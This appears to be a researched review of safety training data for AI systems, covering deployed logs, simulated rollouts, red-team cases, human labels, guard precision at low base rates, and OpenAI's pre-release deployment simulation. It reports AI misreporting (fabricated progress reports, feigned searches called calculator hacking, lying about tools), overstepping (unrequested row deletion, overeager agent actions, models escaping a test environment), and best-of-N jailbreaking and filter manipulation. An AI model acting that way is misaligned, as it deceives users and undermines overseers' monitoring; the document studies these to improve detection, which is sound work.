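# Training data for harm-aware AI: deployed traces, simulated rollouts, red-team cases and human safety labels

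## What safety training data is for and how its quality is judged

Safety training data are the examples from which AI systems learn to recognise harm, avoid causing it, or both. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. An assistant such as ChatGPT uses a large language model to answer people in conversation, while an agent uses one to carry out tasks, such as running code or sending email. Developers want an assistant to help a chemistry student but not a poisoner, and an agent to tidy a database without damaging its records. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a user's request, an assistant's reply or an agent's action as safe or unsafe. The software around it can then block the item or pass it to a person.

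"Harm-aware model" is a useful description that covers assistants, agents and guards, but it is not a standard term. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) uses "harm-aware" in a narrower, statistical sense, for a method that penalises a decision rule when its actions are likely to leave an individual worse off than a baseline action would have.

### Learning from examples and from scores

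In supervised fine-tuning, developers give a model an input and the output they want, then adjust the model's weights to make that output more probable. For a guard, the input is a text and the output is a label. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) trained small Polish-language guards this way on 6,885 texts that more than 1,500 volunteers had rated. The target for each category was the share of a text's raters who put it in that category, so a text that 66% of its raters considered hateful had a target of 0.66 for hate.

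The desired output for an assistant is a whole reply, which a person or a model has to write. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had a model write the replies. They attached the written safety policy to each prompt, recorded the model's reasoning and answer, and discarded answers that a second model judged unsafe. They then removed the policy from the prompts before training, so that the trained model would apply the policy without needing it in the prompt.

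In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Yuan and colleagues use the reward $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ measures how helpful the reply is and $s$ measures how well it complies with the policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A severe violation has $s = 0$, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A curt refusal may be perfectly safe and still get a low reward, because $h$ is low. The data are prompts and a scoring procedure, with no finished answers to copy. The model also learns any mistakes the scorer makes about what is harmful.

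### Four sources

The data is mainly of four kinds. A deployed trace is a conversation or agent run that a developer recorded from real use. A simulated rollout is a trajectory (the full sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results on one task) from an artificial environment, where a language model often plays the user or the tools. A red-team case is an input or trajectory that a person or program produced while trying to make the system fail. A safety label is a judgement that an item is safe or harmful, sometimes with a category or severity.

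| Source | Who produces it | What it represents well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed traces | Users of a released product, and the model that answers them | Ordinary requests, in roughly the proportions in which they occur | Most serious harms, which are rare; users who do not share their data; uses that do not exist yet |
| Simulated rollouts | Language models or programs that stand in for users and tools | Long agent tasks, and dangerous actions that nobody should try on live systems | The detail of real tools and real people; a model may also recognise the simulation |
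| Red-team cases | Testers and attack programs | Determined attackers and known weak points | Ordinary use, and how often attacks happen |
| Human safety labels | Volunteers, paid annotators, clinicians and other experts | What people consider harmful, including borderline cases | A single right answer where raters disagree |

Unlike the other kinds of data, human labels attach to items from other sources. They still involve a sample, because someone has to choose which items the raters see.

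Data sets mix these sources and often add synthetic examples written by a language model. *WildGuard*, a public training set for guards, is 87% synthetic and 11% real conversations between people and models, according to *GSPR* (2025). GPT-4 labeled the data, and human annotators audited 500 of the labels and agreed on the safety of prompts more than 90% of the time. The training data for *AprielGuard* (2025), a guard for both chats and agent runs, is entirely synthetic.

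### Counting a guard's mistakes

A guard can miss a harmful item or flag a harmless one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, for a time, the question "What is protein?" triggered the safety filters on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. An assistant makes a similar mistake when it refuses a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal.

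Four quantities describe these mistakes:

- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the guard flags.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.
- **Precision** is the share of its alarms that are right.
- The **base rate** is the share of all items that are harmful.

Many papers also report F1, which *TRACE* (2026) defines as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is high only if both are.

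Most guards produce a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Changing the threshold to reduce false alarms increases misses, and vice versa. When Wróbel and colleagues corrected an over-sensitive threshold for crime in their smaller guard, its precision on real user prompts rose from 67% to 78%, but its recall fell from 70% to 56% on a benchmark made up almost entirely of requests about crime. Whether that was a good trade depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and on which of the two data sets is more like the prompts the guard will screen.

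### The gap between the data and the world

Let $x$ be one item, such as an exchange or an agent's trajectory. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that it occurs in deployment, and $q_k(x)$ the probability that source $k$ supplies it. Let $y$ be the correct label, with $y = 1$ for harmful, and $\tilde{y}$ the label recorded in the data set. Data from source $k$ are biased if $q_k$ differs from $p$, or if $\tilde{y}$ differs from $y$. In either case, a model that makes few errors on the data can still make many in deployment.

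A difference between the data on which developers train or test a model and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. It has two components, because deployment is itself a mixture:

$$p(x) = \pi\, p(x \mid y=1) + (1-\pi)\, p(x \mid y=0),$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. A source can have the wrong share of harmful items, or its harmful and harmless items can look unlike the real ones.

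In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that public training data looked different from the real inputs to OpenAI's moderation system. The public texts were mostly short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, whereas the real inputs were much longer. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's own traffic, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the score only to 0.086, but also adding 60,000 labelled examples from the real traffic raised it to 0.621. The model had also given high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because so many of its hateful examples were tweets.

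When a benchmark labels harmless items as harmful, a guard's recall looks worse than it is. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 cases in which a guard had disagreed with an English-language benchmark. Of the apparent misses, 77% were harmless items that the benchmark had labelled harmful, such as paraphrasing exercises and obvious exaggeration. Only 3% of the apparent false alarms were label errors. The reviewers had an interest in the result because they were defending their own guard, but the gap between the two rates is hard to explain by that alone.

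Some examples may have no settled correct label. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), mental health clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Statistical methods can correct for some labelling error, but only with some idea of where the errors are.

### What rarity does to precision

If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a guard with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 95 of the 100. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Of its roughly 1,095 alarms, 95 are correct, a precision of about 9%.

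Now test the same guard on a set that is half harmful, with 500,000 items of each kind. It flags 475,000 harmful items and 500 harmless ones, and its precision is 99.9%. Nothing about the guard has changed. With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

When harm is very rare, there are so many harmless items that even a tiny false-positive rate $f$ produces far more false alarms than correct ones. In the first example, the guard's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, a tenth of what it is, for half of its alarms to be correct. Small tests cannot reliably detect this problem. On a test with 600 harmless items, a guard with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would more often than not raise no false alarms.

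One in 10,000 is a realistic rate for some harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. It compares detecting these messages to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At a base rate of 0.05%, the guard in the example would have a precision of about 32%.

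Published results show the same drop. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports a precision of 99.3% for Llama Guard 3 8B, an open guard model from Meta, on a test with 5,761 harmful items and 600 harmless ones. Wróbel and colleagues ran the same model on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users, and its precision was 13.6%. Part of the fall is due to worse performance on the Polish prompts, as the model wrongly flagged 9.3% of them, against 4.8% of the harmless items in the other test. But precision would still have been only about 24% if that rate had stayed at 4.8%, so most of the fall comes from how rare harm was among the Polish prompts.

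Low base rates also reduce the precision of guards that monitor agents. *StepShield* (2026) calculates precision for a test in which 8.1% of agent runs go wrong. A language model acting as judge, with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate, has a precision of 0.60. A cheaper guard that matches patterns has 86% recall, but it flags 78% of harmless runs, so its precision is only 0.089. Even 8.1% is a high base rate. If one run in 10,000 went wrong, only about one in 590 of the judge's alarms would be correct.

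*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, also reports precision at a base rate of 8%. Its target is at least 70% precision while missing no more than a quarter of the bad cases, and none of the models it covers meets both criteria. The 8% is a proxy, since it measures how often users make malicious requests, not how often models misbehave.

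Too little harmless data can distort both a guard's test score and its behavior. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested a Polish guard on a benchmark in which 97% of the items concern crime. They calculated that a program that labels every input "crime" would score 0.910 on one common version of F1. When they used this benchmark to set their own guard's thresholds, the guard flagged every safe input as crime. Adding safe text to the calibration data fixed that but somewhat reduced recall on the hard cases. The share of unsafe items in the training data also matters. *TWGuard* (2026) found that a Taiwanese guard trained at the natural share, 7.2%, had higher precision and slightly lower recall than one trained on a balanced set. Developers can partly correct a guard's scores for a different base rate after training, if they know that rate.

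### Rare harms and representative data

Serious harms are rare in real use, so a random sample of it, though the simplest data to train and test on, contains few of them. A dataset with many serious harms doesn't represent real use.

Markov and colleagues found that 3.4% of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic was undesirable in some way and 0.09% involved self-harm. At that rate, finding 1,000 examples of self-harm would mean labelling about 1.1 million items. So they selected items that their current model scored as likely harmful or classified with low confidence, plus some random ones. About 40% of that selection was undesirable and 1.85% involved self-harm, which reduces the labelling to around 54,000 items. But the selection favours harms that the current model can already partly detect.

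Hard test sets have the opposite problem, because they overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in only 27% of a set of mental health conversations. OpenAI had built the set around cases that its models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports rates for both hard prompts and real use for a later model, GPT-5.4. On prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, 5.7% of its replies were unsafe in the hate category and 1.3% in the self-harm category. In real use the rates were 39.0 and 3.7 per 100,000 replies. The rate on hard prompts was therefore about 150 times the real-use rate for hate and about 350 times for self-harm,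 so no single factor converts one into the other.

Even a very large random sample may contain few or no cases of the worst failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of containing it, and if it does, the developer will most likely have only one example to learn from.

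## Deployed traces: conversations and agent logs from real use

Deployed traces come from real use rather than staged tests, so they can show behaviour that tests misrepresent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test measures. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This surprised the researchers, since one would expect a model to behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

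### From log to dataset

Rules on consent and retention determine which logs exist and who may use them. Permission to store a conversation is separate from permission to train on it. For example, businesses use OpenAI's API to build products such as shop chatbots on its models. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI by default keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but trains on them only if the customer opts in. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the abuse logs.

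Next, the developer removes identifying details. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small downloadable model that finds and masks personal information in text. Masking can also remove the evidence that a label depends on, since "Find out where [NAME] lives" might concern a senator's office or a former partner. Replacing each real name with a consistent invented one at least preserves who did what to whom. Agent logs are harder to clean because tool results can include whole files, other people's email and passwords, and a leaked password may be the harm that the label should record.

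After choosing a sample, the developer has to decide what each label applies to. For *AEGIS2.0*, a public safety dataset, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had people label whole dialogues. A dialogue with a harmful request counted as unsafe even if the model had refused, so the label was wrong for the refusal. The researchers then had three language models vote on whether each reply in the unsafe dialogues was safe. A guard model trained on those votes judged replies much better than one trained on the dialogue labels.

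For agents, the developer must also decide how much of each run to give the guard. The blog mbgsec (2026) reproduces Anthropic's account of a filter that checks its coding agent's actions. Anthropic first removes the agent's commentary, because an agent might write that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion and lead the filter to allow it. Annotators who label runs for such a filter should probably read the same reduced record, because otherwise some labels will depend on text the filter never receives.

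Keeping the raw logs lets a developer correct its labels later. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) summarises an Anthropic risk report on an internal testing setting that turned off both blocking and the record of what the safety classifier would have flagged. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. Anthropic still had the conversations, so it ran Claude Sonnet 5 over them. Staff then read 62 conversations with high-risk flags, leaving out known red-team work, and found none that gave an attacker usable help. Nobody read a comparable sample of the rest, so the finding is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5's flags are reliable.

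### Choosing which conversations to review

Uniform sampling, in which every conversation has the same chance of review, gives an unbiased estimate of the base rate. But when harm is rare, as in the self-harm figures from OpenAI's traffic, it takes a very large number of reviews to find a few harmful conversations.

Most review therefore starts from what a classifier already flags. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 700 of them along with 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers who read only the 10,700 flagged conversations will miss the other 300 harmful ones. If the developer treats everything unflagged as safe, the next classifier trains on those 300 conversations labelled "safe" and tends to miss the same kinds of harm. Measured against those labels, the old classifier also appears to have a recall of 100% rather than 70%.

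The remedy is to review some unflagged conversations too, and to record the probability $\rho_i$ with which each conversation $i$ could enter the review. The estimated number of harmful conversations is then

$$\hat{H} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\rho_i},$$

where $S$ is the set of reviewed conversations and $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful one and 0 otherwise. Every flagged conversation has $\rho_i = 1$ and counts once. If reviewers also read 10,000 of the 989,300 unflagged conversations, each harmful one they find there counts about 99 times.

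In this example they would expect to find three misses, which gives an estimate of about 300 in total. Because three is a small count, it is compatible with anything from about 60 to 870 misses, and so with a recall between 45% and 92%. Reviewing more of the conversations that score just below the threshold can narrow the range, provided that the developer records the sampling probabilities and still samples low-scoring conversations.

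A third method searches traces for indirect signs of harm, such as a user who becomes angry or asks for the same thing five times. It doesn't need a list of harms in advance, so it can find failures that no classifier exists for. Its results depend on how closely those signs correlate with harm.

### Self-assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic described a cheap way to flag conversations across most of its traffic. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Claude assesses each conversation just after it answers. A flag can include a reason, a category of harm, a priority and whether Claude refused. The assessment only marks conversations for later investigation. It blocks nothing, and users do not see it. The system has run since June on a large part of Claude's traffic, and Anthropic has included it in every model since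 Claude Fable 5.

The method needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* that each check uses about ten extra tokens (short pieces of text). That adds less than 2% to the computation, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier system.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, which also makes mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the expensive classifier flags 600 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 468. Its true recall is then between 47%, if it misses all of the other 400, and 87%, if it catches them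 all. In general, if the reference classifier has recall $c$ and no false alarms, the true recall of self-assessment lies between $0.78c$ and $0.78c + (1-c)$. If the reference classifier does raise false alarms, correctly leaving those conversations unflagged counts as a miss for self-assessment.

The false-positive rate may be overstated if the expensive classifier also decided which conversations were harmless, because some of the apparent false alarms could be real harms that it missed. Even if the rate is accurate at 1%, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct if one conversation in 10,000 were harmful. The priority levels are therefore important, because investigators can use them to decide where to start.

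Anthropic also tested whether the method works on kinds of harm missing from its training examples. When it left fraud and cyberattacks out of the examples, Claude still caught 90% of them, according to Prothom Alo. This is good evidence that the training carries over to other categories, but weaker evidence about harms nobody has thought of, because Claude had surely read about fraud and hacking elsewhere in its training.

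In self-assessment, the model reads the whole conversation, so a user who has manipulated it into answering may also have manipulated its judgement of the answer. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harm when users try to get around its safeguards. The filter for coding agents has some protection against this because it never reads the agent's justifications.

Many flags can also come from very few people. In August, self-assessment found more than 100,000 cases related to child sexual abuse that involved a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities. A guard trained on all of them would mostly learn how that one customer writes.

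### Searching through users' reactions

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used a decline in users' mood as a signal of possible misalignment. OpenAI used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for cases where the user's mood worsened, and to assess whether something ChatGPT did might have caused it. The models quoted their evidence, and the system then grouped the findings by theme.

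Some of the failures would have been hard to find without real conversations. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without backing up the data or asking what the user meant. The data loss became apparent only from the user's dismay afterwards. In another conversation, ChatGPT falsely promised to work in the background and made up delivery times and progress reports while the user waited for hours.

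Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore useful for deciding which conversations to read first, but most violations still occur in other conversations. Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of 100,000 conversations, and violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. Reading only the conversations in which the mood worsened would cover 100 violations and miss 950.

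The ones it misses are also those where the user has no reason to be upset, such as when the assistant writes a working scam message or confirms a false belief. The judges did find one likely scam, a request to polish a message asking someone for a gift card, but only because the user's messages sounded distressed. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch. The bias can also count against the assistant, since a judge may be more likely to fault it when the user is angry.

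OpenAI compared the judges with human experts on a mixture of real conversations and red-team cases. The judges rated each problem's severity from 0 to 7. As a judge, GPT-5 came closer to the experts' ratings than the older o3 model, and o3 came closer than o1. The three models ranked in the same order on F1. Precision is probably lower in real use, because the test set had a higher share of problematic conversations than real traffic. The judges also reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being less warm than GPT-4o but saying fewer untrue things. This is a sensible check, but it shows only that the method finds differences people had already noticed.

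### What the logs leave out

Even a perfect sample of the logs covers only what the developer was able to record. Consent settings and product exclusions remove whole groups of users. If hospitals send 5% of an assistant's traffic, all under zero retention, and the assistant often misreads drug doses in clinical notes, the developer could label every conversation it has and never see the error. Giving the remaining conversations more weight would not help, since none of them contain clinical notes.

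Agent logs may over-represent work by AI developers' own staff. Two unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors most uses of its frontier models, including every internal deployment that uses tools. Internal runs avoid many customer privacy problems, but an AI company's staff probably write far more code and handle far fewer insurance claims than its customers do.

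Logs also don't show how the assistant would have answered a blocked request. Suppose a guard stops 500 questions about mixing cleaning products. The log has no answers to them, so nobody can tell how often the assistant would have given a simple safety warning. If the developer labels all 500 as harmful because the guard blocked them, the next guard learns to block them too. Refusals cause a similar problem for guards that read replies, because logs from a cautious assistant contain few harmful replies to learn from. Ghosh and colleagues got harmful replies from Mistral-7B, an older model that complied with many harmful requests. This left them with too few refusals, so they used another model to write 5,200. The resulting data includes both kinds of reply, but reflects how those two models write.

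Real logs go out of date because they preserve the habits of the model that was running. A guard trained on GPT-4o conversations learns from GPT-4o's typical errors and friendly tone. If most of the harmful replies in the log begin with the same cheerful phrase, the guard may learn to rely on that phrase and miss the same advice from a more formal successor. Users' messages also depend on the old model, because they respond to what it has just said. Developers can partly address this by running a new model on the old conversations.

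The logs also contain very few serious harms. Anthropic tested its filter for coding agents on 10,000 actions from real traffic, but it had only 52 real examples of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user authorised. The full system wrongly flagged 0.4% of the ordinary traffic and missed 17% of the overeager actions, or about nine of the 52. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tested 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of a system, of which the filter missed 5.7%. This estimate is more precise because the sample is larger, but it applies only to synthetic attacks.

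### Privacy against detection

Some attacks are visible only across many requests, so detecting them requires storing the requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sends 500 has about a 92% chance of at least one success. A system that checks each request and then deletes it cannot link the failed attempts, which look unremarkable individually.

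On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs for its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that had zero retention. By default its staff cannot read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. A dataset built later from what remains would be an extreme case of selective labelling, since a classifier would have flagged almost all of it.

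OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different arrangement, Private Safety Processing, which the company previewed in August. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they find a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity but none of the text. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share content to appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how it would deal with false positives.

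OpenAI appears to have published the technical white paper it promised for September, because its developer documentation now refers readers to the paper's Appendix A. According to the documentation, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice, and keep their content in encrypted logs that people do not read unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. None of these promises cover images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

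Anthropic then moved in the same direction in September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes logs that stay in the customer's cloud account while automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including stolen credentials. The flags go to the customer. A public beta opened on November 23. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which sees only metadata.

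These systems reduce the conflict for detection much more than for training. A developer that receives "cyberattack, high severity" can suspend an account, but it has no text to train a guard on. Anthropic's version excludes training on the data. The developer could still use customers' reports to estimate precision, the share of alarms that were correct, but not to estimate how many cases the system missed. The reports also depend on customers' honesty, and a company that is misusing the model has less reason to report it than a bank has to report stolen credentials.

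### WildChat and ToxicChat

Few outside researchers can see any of these logs, so many use two public collections instead. One is WildChat, a set of about a million conversations that Wenting Zhao and colleagues released in 2024. The researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a chatbot on Hugging Face to users who agreed to let them collect and publish their conversations. Hugging Face mostly attracts people who work with software. Users did not need an account, and this anonymity may have attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. Automatic classifiers marked about 10% of the users' messages as toxic. That is about three times the share that Markov and colleagues found undesirable in OpenAI's traffic, though the two studies used different definitions and data from different years.

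ToxicChat, which Zi Lin and colleagues released in 2023, contains about 10,000 prompts from visitors to the public demo of Vicuna, an early open chatbot. The visitors were trying out a new model, and some were trying to break it. About 7% of the prompts are toxic. To save work, the researchers used an existing moderation tool to set aside prompts that looked clearly harmless and labelled the rest by hand. Any toxic prompts that were set aside are therefore mislabelled as non-toxic.

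Ghosh and colleagues also note that ToxicChat labels prompts as toxic or not without naming the kind of harm, and that its replies come from a model trained on conversations whose licence restricts commercial use. Both collections consist of ordinary chats with models from 2023 and 2024 and contain no agent runs, so they are of little use for training a guard that has to judge tool calls.

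## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer about to release a new model needs to know how it will behave, but logs only show how an old model behaved. OpenAI's deployment simulation is meant to predict the new model's behavior from those logs. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with the old model, remove its latest reply, and have the unreleased model write a replacement. They count each kind of failure in the new replies to forecast how often it will occur after release.

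This method tests what the new model would have said at a given point in a real conversation. The context stays fixed, including the old model's earlier replies, and only the model changes. Comparing logs from before and after a release cannot isolate the model's effect, because users' requests also change over that period.

### How the simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest. The part it keeps is the opening, which may run to many turns.
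2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that the developer does not yet track.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for a grader, a language model that labels each reply. The share of replies that the grader flags in a category is the forecast for that category.
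5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares those rates with the forecasts.

The forecast assumes that a new model fails about as often when it answers openings from another model's conversations as it does in real use. Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so the forecast estimates the failure rate in ordinary use, which a set of hard prompts cannot supply directly. Covering more situations takes more computation but no extra test-writing. However, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method is practical only for failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages.

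Because the simulation stops after one reply, it cannot show how a user would have responded to the new model or how the conversation would have continued. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

The check after release is also limited because it compares the forecasts with the grader's labels, not with the truth. A grader that misses half of all threats will probably miss about half both before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate. The grader relies on the model's written reasoning to detect many kinds of dishonesty, so it would also miss a model that kept its intentions out of that reasoning.

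### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were split evenly among GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users whose settings allowed this use. The sample excluded conversations from business customers, OpenAI's own staff and the API, as well as any with an attached file, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

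The graders looked for 20 categories of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

The researchers registered three hypotheses in advance. Two were that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates better than two simpler methods. One method assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The other fits a line for each category, relating three earlier models' failure rates on OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts to their rates in real use, and uses that line to forecast the new model's rate. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

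The simulation predicted well whether a failure would become more or less common. OpenAI had difficult prompts for nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, the real rates in these categories changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), while the difficult prompts got it right in seven (54%).

Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concern extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so every comparison between old and new models was a tie, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. If the small changes are included as well, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. The simulation therefore seems better, but the gap between 92% and 54% probably overstates its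 advantage.

It also predicted the rates fairly closely. The median error was 1.5-fold, according to OpenAI, so a typical forecast for a failure with a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. But some failures are hundreds of times more common than others, so assuming that nothing changes would probably also give a high correlation.

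Against that assumption, the simulation did not win. The registered test scores each forecast $p$ with the negative log-likelihood

$$L(p) = -\left[\theta \ln p + (1-\theta)\ln(1-p)\right],$$

where $\theta$ is the rate in real use. The score is lowest when $p = \theta$. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no support for the hypothesis ($p$-value 0.66).

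Common failures dominate this average. For a rare failure, a forecast of half the real rate adds about $0.19\,\theta$ to the score, so the same twofold error costs about 60 times as much for fabricated facts as for harmful replies about mental health. Some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
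| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, which the no-change assumption could not have done. Its worse prediction for fabricated facts roughly cancelled this advantage. The two methods would have performed almost equally on average without calculator hacking, which made the simulation less accurate overall.

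In eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation came closer to the new rate than the no-change assumption did. Among the nine categories with smaller changes, it came closer in only three. OpenAI emphasises the larger changes because they matter most for a release decision. That is reasonable, but nobody knows before release which categories will change, and selecting the ones that did puts the no-change assumption at a disadvantage.

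The simulation beat the rate forecasts from difficult prompts in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they had not settled the final figures in advance. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and those did not beat the difficult prompts by a significant margin. On 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they registered new forecasts from an improved simulation, which clearly beat the difficult prompts. They then found an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts, and correcting it narrowed the simulation's lead to the published result. They also corrected a copying error that had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Both corrections made their own method's advantage look smaller, which is a good reason to trust their account.

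### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

GPT-5.1 introduced a failure that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 in 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it more than tripled.

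To find out why forecasts fail, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations. This splits the error into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right compares replayed and real replies from the same model to the same kind of openings. If it differs from 1 by more than chance, the simulated environment does not match the real product. The second factor keeps the model and the environment fixed and changes only the openings, from GPT-5.4's conversations to GPT-5.2's, so it measures the effect of using old conversations to predict new ones. The two effects can cancel out, so a forecast can look perfect when the environment halves a rate and the old openings double it.

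The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the live product. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live product, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking depends on a tool, so such a mismatch could easily hide it.

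This is encouraging, because a developer can repair its software but cannot collect next month's conversations in advance. However, the four models were closely related and had similar features. A release that gave ChatGPT a new ability, such as making purchases, could lead to requests that appear in none of the old openings. Using more recent openings may help with gradual change, since a single model's failure rates often varied more from week to week than they did between one model and the next. Some of that weekly variation may be due to OpenAI changing the models' standing instructions during the same period.

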